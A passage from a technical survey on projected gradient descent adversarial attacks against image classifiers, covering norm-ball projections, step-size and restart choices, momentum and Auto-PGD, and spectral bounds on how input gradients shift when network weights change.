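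$$\delta_i\ \mapsto\ \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,\,0).$$

This operation is called soft-thresholding. The threshold $\lambda$ must make the remaining absolute values add up to $\varepsilon$, and a sorting-based algorithm finds it in time proportional to $d\log d$ for $d$ entries. For $\delta=(0.09,\,0.05,\,-0.01)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is $\lambda=0.02$ and the projection is $(0.07,\,0.03,\,0)$. The projection is sparser than $\delta$ and has a different direction.

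The projection must also respect the valid pixel range. Under the maximum norm, clipping each pixel to the tighter limit on either side is exact. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the combined rule for pixels from 0 to 255:

$$x'_i\ \mapsto\ \min\{255,\ x_i+\varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x_i-\varepsilon,\ x'_i\}\}.$$

Under the other two norms, projecting onto the ball and then clipping the pixels gives a valid image, but not always the nearest one. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ under the $\ell_1$ norm, the first pixel can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches white, and a step gives the perturbation $(0.15,\,0.05)$. Projecting by soft-thresholding gives $(0.10,\,0)$, and clipping then gives $(0.05,\,0)$, which uses only half the budget. The nearest permitted perturbation is $(0.05,\,0.05)$.

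Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that the exact projection also takes time proportional to $d\log d$. They proved that projecting and then clipping never leaves a larger $\ell_1$ perturbation than the exact projection and often leaves a smaller one, so the attack cannot reach part of the permitted set. The problem is worst for $\ell_1$ because its budgets are large. A typical $\ell_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for the Euclidean norm and 8/255 for the maximum norm.

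Pixel limits alter the steepest $\ell_1$ direction as well. Without them, the best step changes a single entry. With them, no pixel can change by more than 1, so a step of $\ell_1$ size 12 must change at least 12 entries, and for a random image the expected number is above 24. Croce and Hein built an attack that begins by changing a fifth of all entries at once and then gradually changes fewer. With 100 iterations, it reduced the accuracy of their own $\ell_1$-trained network to 61.3 per cent, against 66.6 per cent for SLIDE, an earlier projected gradient attack that changes a fixed number of entries per step. It was stronger than SLIDE on 11 of 12 networks. The improvement can't all be attributed to the projection, because the new attack also adapts its step size and spends its first 60 iterations in balls of radius $3\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$.

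### How ε, α and r interact

Each step has length at most $\alpha$, and projection never lengthens a perturbation, so an attack that starts from zero has $\|\delta^r\|\le r\alpha$ after $r$ steps. If $r\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon$, the attack cannot reach the boundary of the ball. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $r=5$, the perturbation never exceeds 0.05, and raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 would not change the attack. A researcher who raises $\varepsilon$ without adjusting $\alpha$ or $r$ may therefore conclude that a network resists large perturbations when the attack produced only small ones.

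An attack that starts from zero perturbation must travel at least $\varepsilon$ to reach the boundary. An attack that starts at a random point may have to cross to the opposite side of the ball, a distance of up to $2\varepsilon$. The step size $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$ is therefore a natural choice, because it is the smallest that lets the attack cross the whole ball in $r$ steps.

Large steps have the opposite problem. Under the maximum norm, a step of $\alpha\ge2\varepsilon$ takes every entry with a non-zero gradient to its limit, wherever it was before:

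$$\delta^{i+1}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^i).$$

Each iteration is then a new FGSM perturbation computed from the gradient at the previous corner, and the attack can only jump between corners. The effect is weaker in the Euclidean case. If $\alpha>\varepsilon$, earlier steps still have some influence, but the last gradient mostly sets the direction, and the angle between it and the new perturbation is at most $\arcsin(\varepsilon/\alpha)$, or 30 degrees at $\alpha=2\varepsilon$.

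Smaller steps follow the gradient more closely but require more iterations. Under the maximum norm, $\alpha$ also sets how finely the attack can adjust a pixel. If the attack starts from a zero perturbation with $\alpha=\varepsilon/4$, each entry of the perturbation can take only nine values, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ in steps of $\varepsilon/4$, as long as the pixel stays away from the limits of its valid range.

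### Step sizes in the original papers

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level out of 255 per step. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that they set the number of iterations by a heuristic formula, $\min(\varepsilon+4,\,1.25\varepsilon)$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives the same formula but rounds the result down. For $\varepsilon=16$ this means 20 steps, only slightly more than the minimum needed to reach the boundary.

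Mądry and colleagues started from random points and used sign steps because they make the step size simpler to choose. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.3$. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0-to-255 scale, they trained with 7 steps of 2 and tested with up to 20.

Farnia and colleagues took $r=15$ Euclidean steps of length $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$, which is 0.33 for $\varepsilon=2.44$ on CIFAR-10. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the same rule with 40 steps when varying $\varepsilon$ on MNIST.

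Recent evaluations tend to use more and larger steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ on networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used the same step size with up to 1,000 steps.

| Attack | $\alpha$ | $r$ | Path length $r\alpha$ |
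|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, $\varepsilon=16$ | $\varepsilon/16$ | 20 | $1.25\varepsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | $\varepsilon/30$ | 40 | $1.33\varepsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | $\varepsilon/4$ | 7 | $1.75\varepsilon$ |
| Farnia and colleagues | $2\varepsilon/15$ | 15 | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | $\varepsilon/4$ | 20 | $5\varepsilon$ |
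| Durgule | $\varepsilon/4$ | 20 | $5\varepsilon$ |
| Doldo and colleagues | $\varepsilon/4$ | up to 1,000 | up to $250\varepsilon$ |

With a random start in the MNIST setting, an entry that begins below $-\varepsilon/3$ cannot reach $+\varepsilon$ with a path of $1.33\varepsilon$, even if its gradient stays positive throughout. Ignoring pixel limits, a third of all entries begin too far from $+\varepsilon$ to reach it, and another third begin too far from $-\varepsilon$. This may partly explain why 100 steps worked better than 40 on that network.

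### Random starts and restarts

A random start helps because the gradient at the centre of the ball can be uninformative, as the worked example showed, and a small displacement corrects this. It also helps because the loss can have many local maxima. A tester can run the attack from several starting points and count it as successful if any run changes the label, so extra restarts can lower a network's measured accuracy but not raise it.

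Restarting the attack from more points usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2 per cent with one start and 90.4 per cent with twenty. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network on which 100 steps from a single start lowered accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9 per cent on a subset of 1,000 images.

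Restarts still help on newer architectures. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised the attack success rate on all four datasets for both vision transformers and CLIP models, which match images with text. Whether the separate runs end at the same perturbation depends on the network.

### Oscillation and momentum

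A fixed step size can prevent the attack from converging. Let the loss be $\delta_1-20(\delta_2-0.01)^2$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and sign steps of $\alpha=0.025$ from zero. The first entry climbs to 0.1 in four steps and stays there. The best value for the second entry is 0.01, but a step from 0 lands on 0.025 and the next one returns to 0. The second entry keeps alternating between these two values, so it never reaches 0.01 however many iterations the attack runs.

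Doldo and colleagues found that failed attacks often enter such cycles on the boundary of the maximum-norm ball. An attack that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat itself, because each step depends only on the current perturbation. Their method therefore records a short code for every perturbation and stops at the first repeat. It gave the same accuracy figures as the full 1,000-step attack with up to 96 per cent fewer iterations. On two of the twelve networks it saved less than 2 per cent, because most failed attacks there did not enter a cycle within 1,000 steps.

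In one of their examples, a two-step cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. For sign vectors without zeros, the cosine is the share of matching signs minus the share of differing ones, so about 15 per cent of the signs flipped at each step. The other 85 per cent of entries must already have been at their limits, or they would have kept moving. The flipping entries move by at most $\alpha=\varepsilon/4$. Ignoring the limits on valid pixels, the two perturbations in the cycle are therefore at most about 6 degrees apart, far less than the step directions.

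Oscillation can matter more when the attack needs a specific output. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) studies attacks on models that answer questions about images. On five sample inputs, the loss under fixed-step PGD began to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Momentum did not stop this, but gradually shrinking the step size did. A simpler precaution is to keep the best perturbation found so far instead of the last one.

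Momentum combines the current gradient with earlier ones, so components that keep changing sign partly cancel. Dong and colleagues added it to the basic iterative method to steady the direction from step to step. It seems to help only slightly in attacks on a known network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) compares plain and momentum attacks on the ImageNet network Inception v3 for 1 to 20 iterations, and their success curves coincide.

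Momentum helps more when the steps are too long. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested both versions with 100 iterations and five restarts. These are the accuracies that remained on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Step size | Plain PGD | PGD with momentum |
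|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon/10$ | 44.93% | 44.94% |
| $\varepsilon/4$ | 44.83% | 44.81% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | 46.46% | 44.99% |

### Adaptive step sizes

The best fixed step size varies between networks. On the network above, accuracy differs by less than two points across the three step sizes. On another CIFAR-10 defence in the same comparison, plain PGD left 67.4 per cent accuracy with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 57.3 per cent with steps of $2\varepsilon$. Testing with only small steps would have overestimated that network's robustness by about ten points.

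Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with $\alpha=2\varepsilon$, adds a momentum term, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
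- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After each halving, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. The early large steps explore the ball, and the later small ones refine the result. A longer budget extends the large-step phase, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from those of a 100-step run.

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks, even though the best version was chosen separately for each network. On average, Auto-PGD left the networks with 54.00 per cent accuracy, only slightly below the 54.84 per cent left by the best single fixed-step version. Auto-PGD lost mainly on defences that make gradients uninformative, where steps of $2\varepsilon$ did best. Croce and Hein suggest that an attack with steps this large works like an informed random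 search.

Doldo and colleagues dispute this benefit and report that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but some of their Auto-PGD figures look wrong. For one widely tested CIFAR-10 network, they report 69.35 per cent accuracy under Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.47 per cent. The two papers' plain PGD results for the same network are close, at 62.01 and 61.86 per cent. Doldo's team found the largest advantages for plain PGD, of 7 to 11 points, on that network and three others. On the remaining three networks, the two attacks were within about 1.3 points of each other. It is safer to conclude that the two attacks are similarly strong on ordinary adversarially trained networks and that Auto-PGD mainly protects against a bad choice of step size.

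Auto-PGD is still used as part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new defence.

### Raw gradients instead of unit directions

Textbook gradient ascent omits the normalisation and moves by a multiple of the gradient itself:

$$\delta^{i+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^i+\eta\,g^i\big).$$

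The step length is now $\eta\|g^i\|_2$, so steps shrink near a flat maximum. This removes one cause of oscillation and makes the method easier to analyse. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, using a wide two-layer network with random weights, a smooth activation and a squared loss. They proved that for small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, the attack very probably comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of a local maximum in on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. By that bound, halving the distance requires dividing $\eta$ by four and running sixteen times as many iterations. To converge fully, their attack has to shrink $\eta$ over time. The theorem describes networks at the start of training, so it is weak evidence about trained ones.

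Raw gradients work badly with cross-entropy when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the correct one, the input gradient of the loss is

$$g=(1-p)\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $z$ denotes the network's scores. If the gradient of the score difference stays about the same, a step taken at $p=0.999$ is 500 times shorter than one at $p=0.5$. Normalised steps avoid this, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found such a case, a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every gradient entry was exactly zero. PGD left it with 78.94 per cent accuracy, while AutoAttack brought it down to 40.22 per cent. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, was enough to make PGD much more effective.

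### Success as the iteration count grows

At a fixed $\varepsilon$, most of the gain comes early. Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies on their adversarially trained networks, with one start per attack:

| Network | FGSM | Shorter PGD | Longer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 95.6% | 93.2% (40 steps) | 91.8% (100 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=8$ | 56.1% | 50.0% (7 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

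The step size stayed the same within each row, so the longer attacks also had longer paths, and the figures don't separate the benefit of extra gradients from that of extra distance. Croce and Hein varied the step size from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$ over 1,000 iterations. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes. Those smallest step sizes gave no better final results. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) likewise reports only a marginal drop in accuracy between 100 and 1,000 steps.

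The 2025 measurements of Doldo and colleagues show why the curve flattens. On twelve defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the median successful attack needed two or three steps. A few images took far more steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. For all but one of the ImageNet networks, accuracy under 1,000 steps of plain PGD was within one percentage point of accuracy under an ensemble of attacks that takes much more computation. The gap reached 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, so a flat curve does not prove that the attack has found every adversarial example.

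Once the attack has levelled off, attack power matters much more than iteration count. Durgule trained a small network on perturbations with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and attacked it with 20 steps and three restarts. The network's accuracy fell from 73.0 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 8.4 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.2$.

Durgule also recorded the cosine between successive gradients at $\varepsilon=0.1$. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.20 for one trained with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Although its gradients were less steady, the second network was slightly harder to attack at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and it kept 68.2 per cent accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.2$. This result comes from one small architecture on one dataset, but it is enough to show that the steadiness of gradients along the path is not a general measure of how well a network resists attack.

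## How far the input gradient moves when the weights change

When the weights change from $w$ to $w+u$, an attack can change for two reasons. The new network has a different gradient at the same input, and a multi-step attack may also reach a different input, where the gradient differs again. For any two inputs $x'$ and $x''$ in the ball,

$$\|g_{w+u}(x'')-g_w(x')\|_2\le D+L\,\|x''-x'\|_2 .$$

A single-step attack from the unperturbed input involves only the gradient shift $D$, while a multi-step attack also involves $L$. The spectral norms that limit $L$ also limit $D$.

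### How far the scores move

Suppose layer $i$ changes from $W_i$ to $W_i+U_i$. Write $\rho_i=\|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$ for the relative change, and $P_k=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\|W_j\|_2$ for the product of the first $k$ spectral norms. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved that if every $\rho_i$ is at most $1/d$, the scores of a $d$-layer ReLU network move by at most

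$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2\le e\,\|x\|_2\,P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i ,$$

where $e\approx2.718$.

The proof follows the signal through the network. Let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between the old and new outputs of layer $k$. The next layer stretches this difference by at most $\|W_{k+1}\|_2+\|U_{k+1}\|_2$. The change in its own weights adds at most $\|U_{k+1}\|_2$ times the length of the incoming signal, which is at most $\|x\|_2P_k$. Together,

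$$\Delta_{k+1}\le(1+\rho_{k+1})\|W_{k+1}\|_2\,\Delta_k+\rho_{k+1}\|x\|_2P_{k+1}.$$

Each layer contributes a factor of at most $1+1/d$, so together the $d$ layers contribute at most $(1+1/d)^d$, which is less than $e$. The argument requires only that the activation has a slope of at most 1 and that $\sigma(0)=0$, so Farnia and colleagues could also apply it to smooth activations.

Solving the recursion exactly gives the slightly sharper limit $\|x\|_2P_d\big[\prod_i(1+\rho_i)-1\big]$, which some networks reach. For example, three linear layers of one unit each, with every weight equal to 2, turn an input of 1 into an output of 8. Raising each weight by 1 per cent raises the output by about 0.24, which equals the sharper limit. The version with $e$ gives 0.65.

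Spectral norms suit weight changes that are small relative to a whole layer. For changes that are small in each individual weight, such as rounding errors, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between two classes' scores. If only one layer changes, the bound uses the actual size of the signal entering that layer instead of the worst-case product over the earlier layers.

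### From the scores to the gradient

The gradient needs stronger assumptions than the scores. Farnia and colleagues bound its movement under these conditions:

- The activation satisfies $\sigma(0)=0$, its slope never exceeds 1 in size (it is 1-Lipschitz), and its slope changes by at most 1 per unit of input (it is 1-smooth).
- For any fixed label, the loss is also 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth as a function of the scores.
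- The network has the layered form above, without bias terms, and every $\rho_i$ is at most $1/d$.

Cross-entropy narrowly fails the second condition because its gradient with respect to the scores can have length $\sqrt2$. Dividing the loss by $\sqrt2$ fixes this without changing any attack direction.

By the chain rule, $g_w=J_w^{\top}h_w$. Here $J_w$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score responds to each input number, and $h_w$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. Adding and subtracting $J_w^{\top}h_{w+u}$ splits the change in two:

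$$g_{w+u}-g_w=(J_{w+u}-J_w)^{\top}h_{w+u}+J_w^{\top}(h_{w+u}-h_w).$$

In the second term, $h$ changes by no more than the scores do because the loss is 1-smooth, and the Jacobian scales that change by at most $P_d$. The term is therefore at most $e\|x\|_2P_d^2\sum_i\rho_i$.

In the first term, $h_{w+u}$ has length at most 1, so only the change in the Jacobian matters. The Jacobian grows by one layer at a time, $J^{(k+1)}=W_{k+1}A_kJ^{(k)}$, where the diagonal matrix $A_k$ holds the slopes of the activations after layer $k$. Any of these three factors can change. If $E_k$ is the spectral norm of the change in $J^{(k)}$, then

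$$E_{k+1}\le\|W_{k+1}\|_2E_k+\|U_{k+1}\|_2\|J^{(k)}_{w+u}\|_2+\big(1+\tfrac1d\big)\|W_{k+1}\|_2\|J^{(k)}_{w+u}\|_2\,\Delta_k .$$

The last part depends on the 1-smooth activation: if the signals move by $\Delta_k$, no slope can change by more than $\Delta_k$. Induction over the layers and the second term above then give a bound at a single input. An input in the ball can have length up to $\|x\|_2+\varepsilon$, so

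$$D\le e^2P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\rho_i+(\|x\|_2+\varepsilon)\,P_i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\rho_j\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of new weights on the Jacobian. The second arises because changed signals reach different points on the activation curves and the loss. For a single-step attack from $x$, $\varepsilon$ drops out.

Halving every weight change halves this bound. For very small changes, the factor $e^2\approx7.4$ is unnecessary, because the powers of $1+\rho_i$ that it replaces are all close to 1.

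The rest of the formula can also be loose. One example is a network with two layers of one unit each, weights of 1, a tanh activation, an input of 1, and a loss equal to the output. Its gradient is 0.4200, and raising both weights by 1 per cent makes it 0.4219. The formula limits this change to 0.37, which is about 190 times the actual change. The larger weights raise the gradient directly but also lower the tanh slope, which reduces it. The proof adds these two effects as if they changed the gradient in the same direction.

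No gradient is longer than the product of its network's spectral norms, so two gradients from nearly identical networks can differ by at most about $2P_d$. For five layers of spectral norm 1 in the CIFAR-10 setting above, with $\varepsilon=2.44$ and an average input length of about 49, the long formula is below this simpler limit only if each layer changes by less than about 0.035 per cent, although the assumptions permit changes of 20 per cent.

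### The spectral bound on L

Farnia and colleagues prove their bound on $L$ in the same way, but they move the input and keep the weights fixed. The chain rule again splits the bound into two parts. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores changes by at most $P_d$ per unit of input distance, and the Jacobian multiplies this by at most $P_d$, so the first part is $P_d^2$. The second part is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian.

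Call that constant $M_k$ for the first $k$ layers. A single layer has a constant Jacobian, so $M_1=0$. Adding a layer gives

$$M_{k+1}\le\|W_{k+1}\|_2\,(M_k+P_k^2).$$

One factor $P_k$ limits how fast the incoming signals move and hence how fast the slopes change. The other is the largest possible stretch of the earlier Jacobian. Dividing by $P_{k+1}$ turns the recursion into a sum, so $M_d\le P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}P_i$. Adding the loss's share gives the bound quoted earlier, in shorter notation:

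$$L\le P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d}P_i .$$

The intermediate formula in the original proof has a superfluous term for the first layer, but starting from $M_1=0$ gives the stated result.

If every layer has spectral norm $\beta$, the bound grows roughly like $\beta^{2d}$. For five layers it gives the following values, with the bound on $D$ calculated for a 0.1 per cent change in every layer and $\|x\|_2+\varepsilon=1$:

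| Spectral norm of each layer | Longest possible gradient | Bound on $L$ | Bound on $D$ | Simple limit on $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 10.5 | 265 | 8.0 | 21 |
| 3 | 243 | 88,209 | 2,955 | 487 |

At norm 3, the bound on $D$ is useless even for this tiny change and short input. Adding layers has a similar effect. With ten layers of norm 1.6, the bound on $L$ is about 32,000.

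Even a small $L$ can be too large to give a useful bound at a given attack power. With five layers of norm 1 and $\varepsilon=2.44$, the smoothness bound allows the gradient to change by up to $5\times2.44=12.2$ from the centre of the ball to its edge. But the gradient's length never exceeds 1, so it cannot change by more than 2. The smoothness bound is tighter than this limit only for distances below 0.4.

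The middle row of the table corresponds to a CIFAR-10 experiment in which Farnia and colleagues capped the spectral norms of the layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, at 1.6. For a convolutional layer, the relevant norm is that of the whole linear map from the layer's input to its output. Capping only the small filter at 1.6 left the two convolutional layers with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45, because a filter uses the same pixel several times. If these were the first two of five layers and the others had norm 1.6, the bound on $L$ would be about 127,000 instead of 265.

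### Why ReLU networks have no finite L

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, write a ReLU network using diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which units are active. These are the slope matrices $A_k$ above. They are fixed within each linear region, so the gradient of a score with respect to the input is constant there and can jump only at the borders. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can also jump at the borders, but it varies smoothly within each region because the predicted probabilities change with the input.

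A small change in the weights can cause the same jump at a fixed input. For example, a single ReLU with weights $(1,\,1.001)$ and input $(1,\,-1)$ receives $-0.001$, so its output is zero. If the loss equals the output, the gradient is also zero. If the second weight is lowered to 0.999, the ReLU receives and outputs $+0.001$, and the gradient becomes $(1,\,0.999)$, which has length 1.41. This weight change of 0.14 per cent barely moves the output, as the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues requires, but it takes the gradient from zero to its full length. A still smaller weight change that moved the value the ReLU receives from negative to positive would cause a jump of almost the same size.

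Softplus, $\sigma(z)=\frac1c\ln(1+e^{cz})$, replaces the ReLU's corner with a curve, and a larger $c$ matches the ReLU more closely. With $c=10$, the same weight change moves the gradient by only 0.006. The slope of softplus changes by at most $c/4$ per unit of input, so a larger $c$ also raises $L$.

Not every smooth activation satisfies the assumptions behind the bounds:

| Activation | Formula | Largest slope | Fastest change of slope | Value at 0 |
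|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | 1 | Unlimited | 0 |
| ELU | $z$ if $z\ge0$, otherwise $e^z-1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | $\tanh z$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Softplus, $c=1$ | $\ln(1+e^z)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| SiLU | $z/(1+e^{-z})$ | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0 |

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. ELU and tanh satisfy all the conditions. Softplus fails because it is not zero at zero, so the limit on the signal's length no longer holds. SiLU and GELU are slightly too steep, so each activation layer multiplies the bound on how far the network can stretch its input by up to 1.10 for SiLU or 1.13 for GELU.

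Some results are somewhat more favourable to ReLUs. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that the training loss of a very wide ReLU network is nearly smooth as a function of the weights close to a random starting point. However, the result concerns gradients in the weights, not in the input, and they concede that the widths in their theorem may be far from practical. Farnia and colleagues found that ReLU and ELU versions of AlexNet generalised about equally well. With capped spectral norms, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63 per cent with ReLU and 60 per cent with ELU under the Euclidean single-step attack, and 62 and 61 per cent under the multi-step attack.

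### Smooth activations in adversarial training

A smoother gradient may make the attacks used in training more effective. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested this on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with ImageNet photographs. They kept the ReLUs when computing the network's output but used the slope of softplus with $c=10$ when computing gradients. This separates the effect on the attack from the effect on the weight updates. They trained on single-step attacks and tested with 200 steps, both with a maximum-norm budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale:

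| Where the softplus slope replaced the ReLU slope | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smoothed slope also gave a better attack direction on ReLU networks that were already trained. It lowered accuracy under a single-step attack from 16.9 to 12.9 per cent on a normally trained network, but only from 48.7 to 48.0 per cent on an adversarially trained one. Replacing the activation itself had a larger effect on training. Accuracy under the 200-step attack was 38.7 per cent with softplus and 42.3 per cent with SiLU.

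Later results on CIFAR-10 give weaker support for smooth activations. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that SiLU did best but that other smooth activations did not reliably help. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) finds that ReLU usually wins under basic adversarial training and SiLU helps under more advanced methods, though the results depend on settings such as weight decay. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack was 41.4 per cent with ordinary softplus, 48.5 per cent with ReLU and 49.0 per cent with SiLU.

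The low score of softplus suggests that an activation can be too smooth. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* by varying how sharply the activation bends, measured by its largest second derivative (the fastest change of slope in the table above). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each value of $c$ from 1 to 50, using three related families of activations, including softplus and a generalised SiLU. In all three families, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. At 7, accuracy was between 54.5 and 54.8 per cent, compared with 51.4 per cent for ReLU and 51.7 per cent for GELU.

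The best activations in this experiment therefore break the 1-smooth assumption by a factor of four to ten. The peak also appeared with a wider network, two other training methods and the harder CIFAR-100 dataset. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain. Sharpness alone can't explain the results, since ELU has a larger second derivative than GELU or SiLU but had the lowest score, 43.1 per cent. Still, an activation chosen to minimise the bound on $L$ would probably give a less robust network.

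### Measured smoothness against the bounds

The best evidence on how loose the spectral bounds are in trained networks concerns the Lipschitz constant of the scores, whose worst-case bound is $P_d$. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared $P_d$ with the largest Jacobian norm at the training points, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

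On a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, they could also search the whole input square. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points across the square, while the bound was 389.1. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the bound exceeded the measured value by about 40 orders of magnitude. To check for larger Jacobians away from the training images, they tested mixtures of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobians in a ResNet-18. The norms rose by less than a factor of two.

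The bound on $L$ is at least $P_d^2$, so for a deep smooth network it is likely to be even looser. The constants also grow during training, so a value measured early can be much smaller than the final one. In a fully connected network with 256-unit hidden layers, Khromov and Singh found that the measured value rose by a factor of 63 and the bound by a factor of 66.

For a twice-differentiable loss, the input Hessian measures local smoothness directly. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes near a given input, and $L$ is the highest such rate over all inputs. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, but it doesn't have to be computed in full. Its product with a vector $v$ is the gradient of $g^{\top}v$, which takes about as much computation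 as a few ordinary gradients. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes how the Lanczos algorithm finds the largest eigenvalues from a series of these products.

This measurement can mislead for ReLU networks. Inside a linear region, the Hessian reflects only the curvature of the loss in the scores. It omits the gradient's jumps at the borders, so it can be small even though $L$ is infinite. Comparing gradients at two points a realistic distance apart, as Durgule did along an attack path, includes the jumps.

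Training settings affect the curvature too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) study maps that use input gradients to show which pixels influenced a prediction, and which are unreliable if a tiny change to the image alters the gradient. They argue that higher learning rates lead training towards weights where the loss has lower curvature, and that this also lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Their proof assumes a twice-differentiable loss, training close to convergence, and a condition on how the signals in each layer scale with the learning rate.

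The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Higher learning rates made the gradient maps more stable and took almost no extra time, while penalising curvature directly took about four times as long. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in how stable their gradients are, even if both reach similar accuracy.

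## How stable the single-step direction is

The Euclidean FGM perturbation is the gradient at the unperturbed input $x$, rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. When the weights change from $w$ to $w+u$, the perturbation changes only because this gradient does. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients at $x$ before and after the change, then $\|g'-g\|_2\le D$.

### Rescaling two gradients

Rescaling short vectors to length 1 magnifies the difference between them. The vectors $(0.01,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.01)$ are 0.014 apart, but after rescaling they are 1.41 apart. Any bound on how far the perturbation moves therefore needs a lower limit on the length of the gradient.

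Farnia and colleagues prove the necessary inequality as their Lemma 4. If the longer of the two vectors has norm at least $\kappa$, then

$$\Big\|\varepsilon\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\varepsilon\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}\Big\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|g-g'\|.$$

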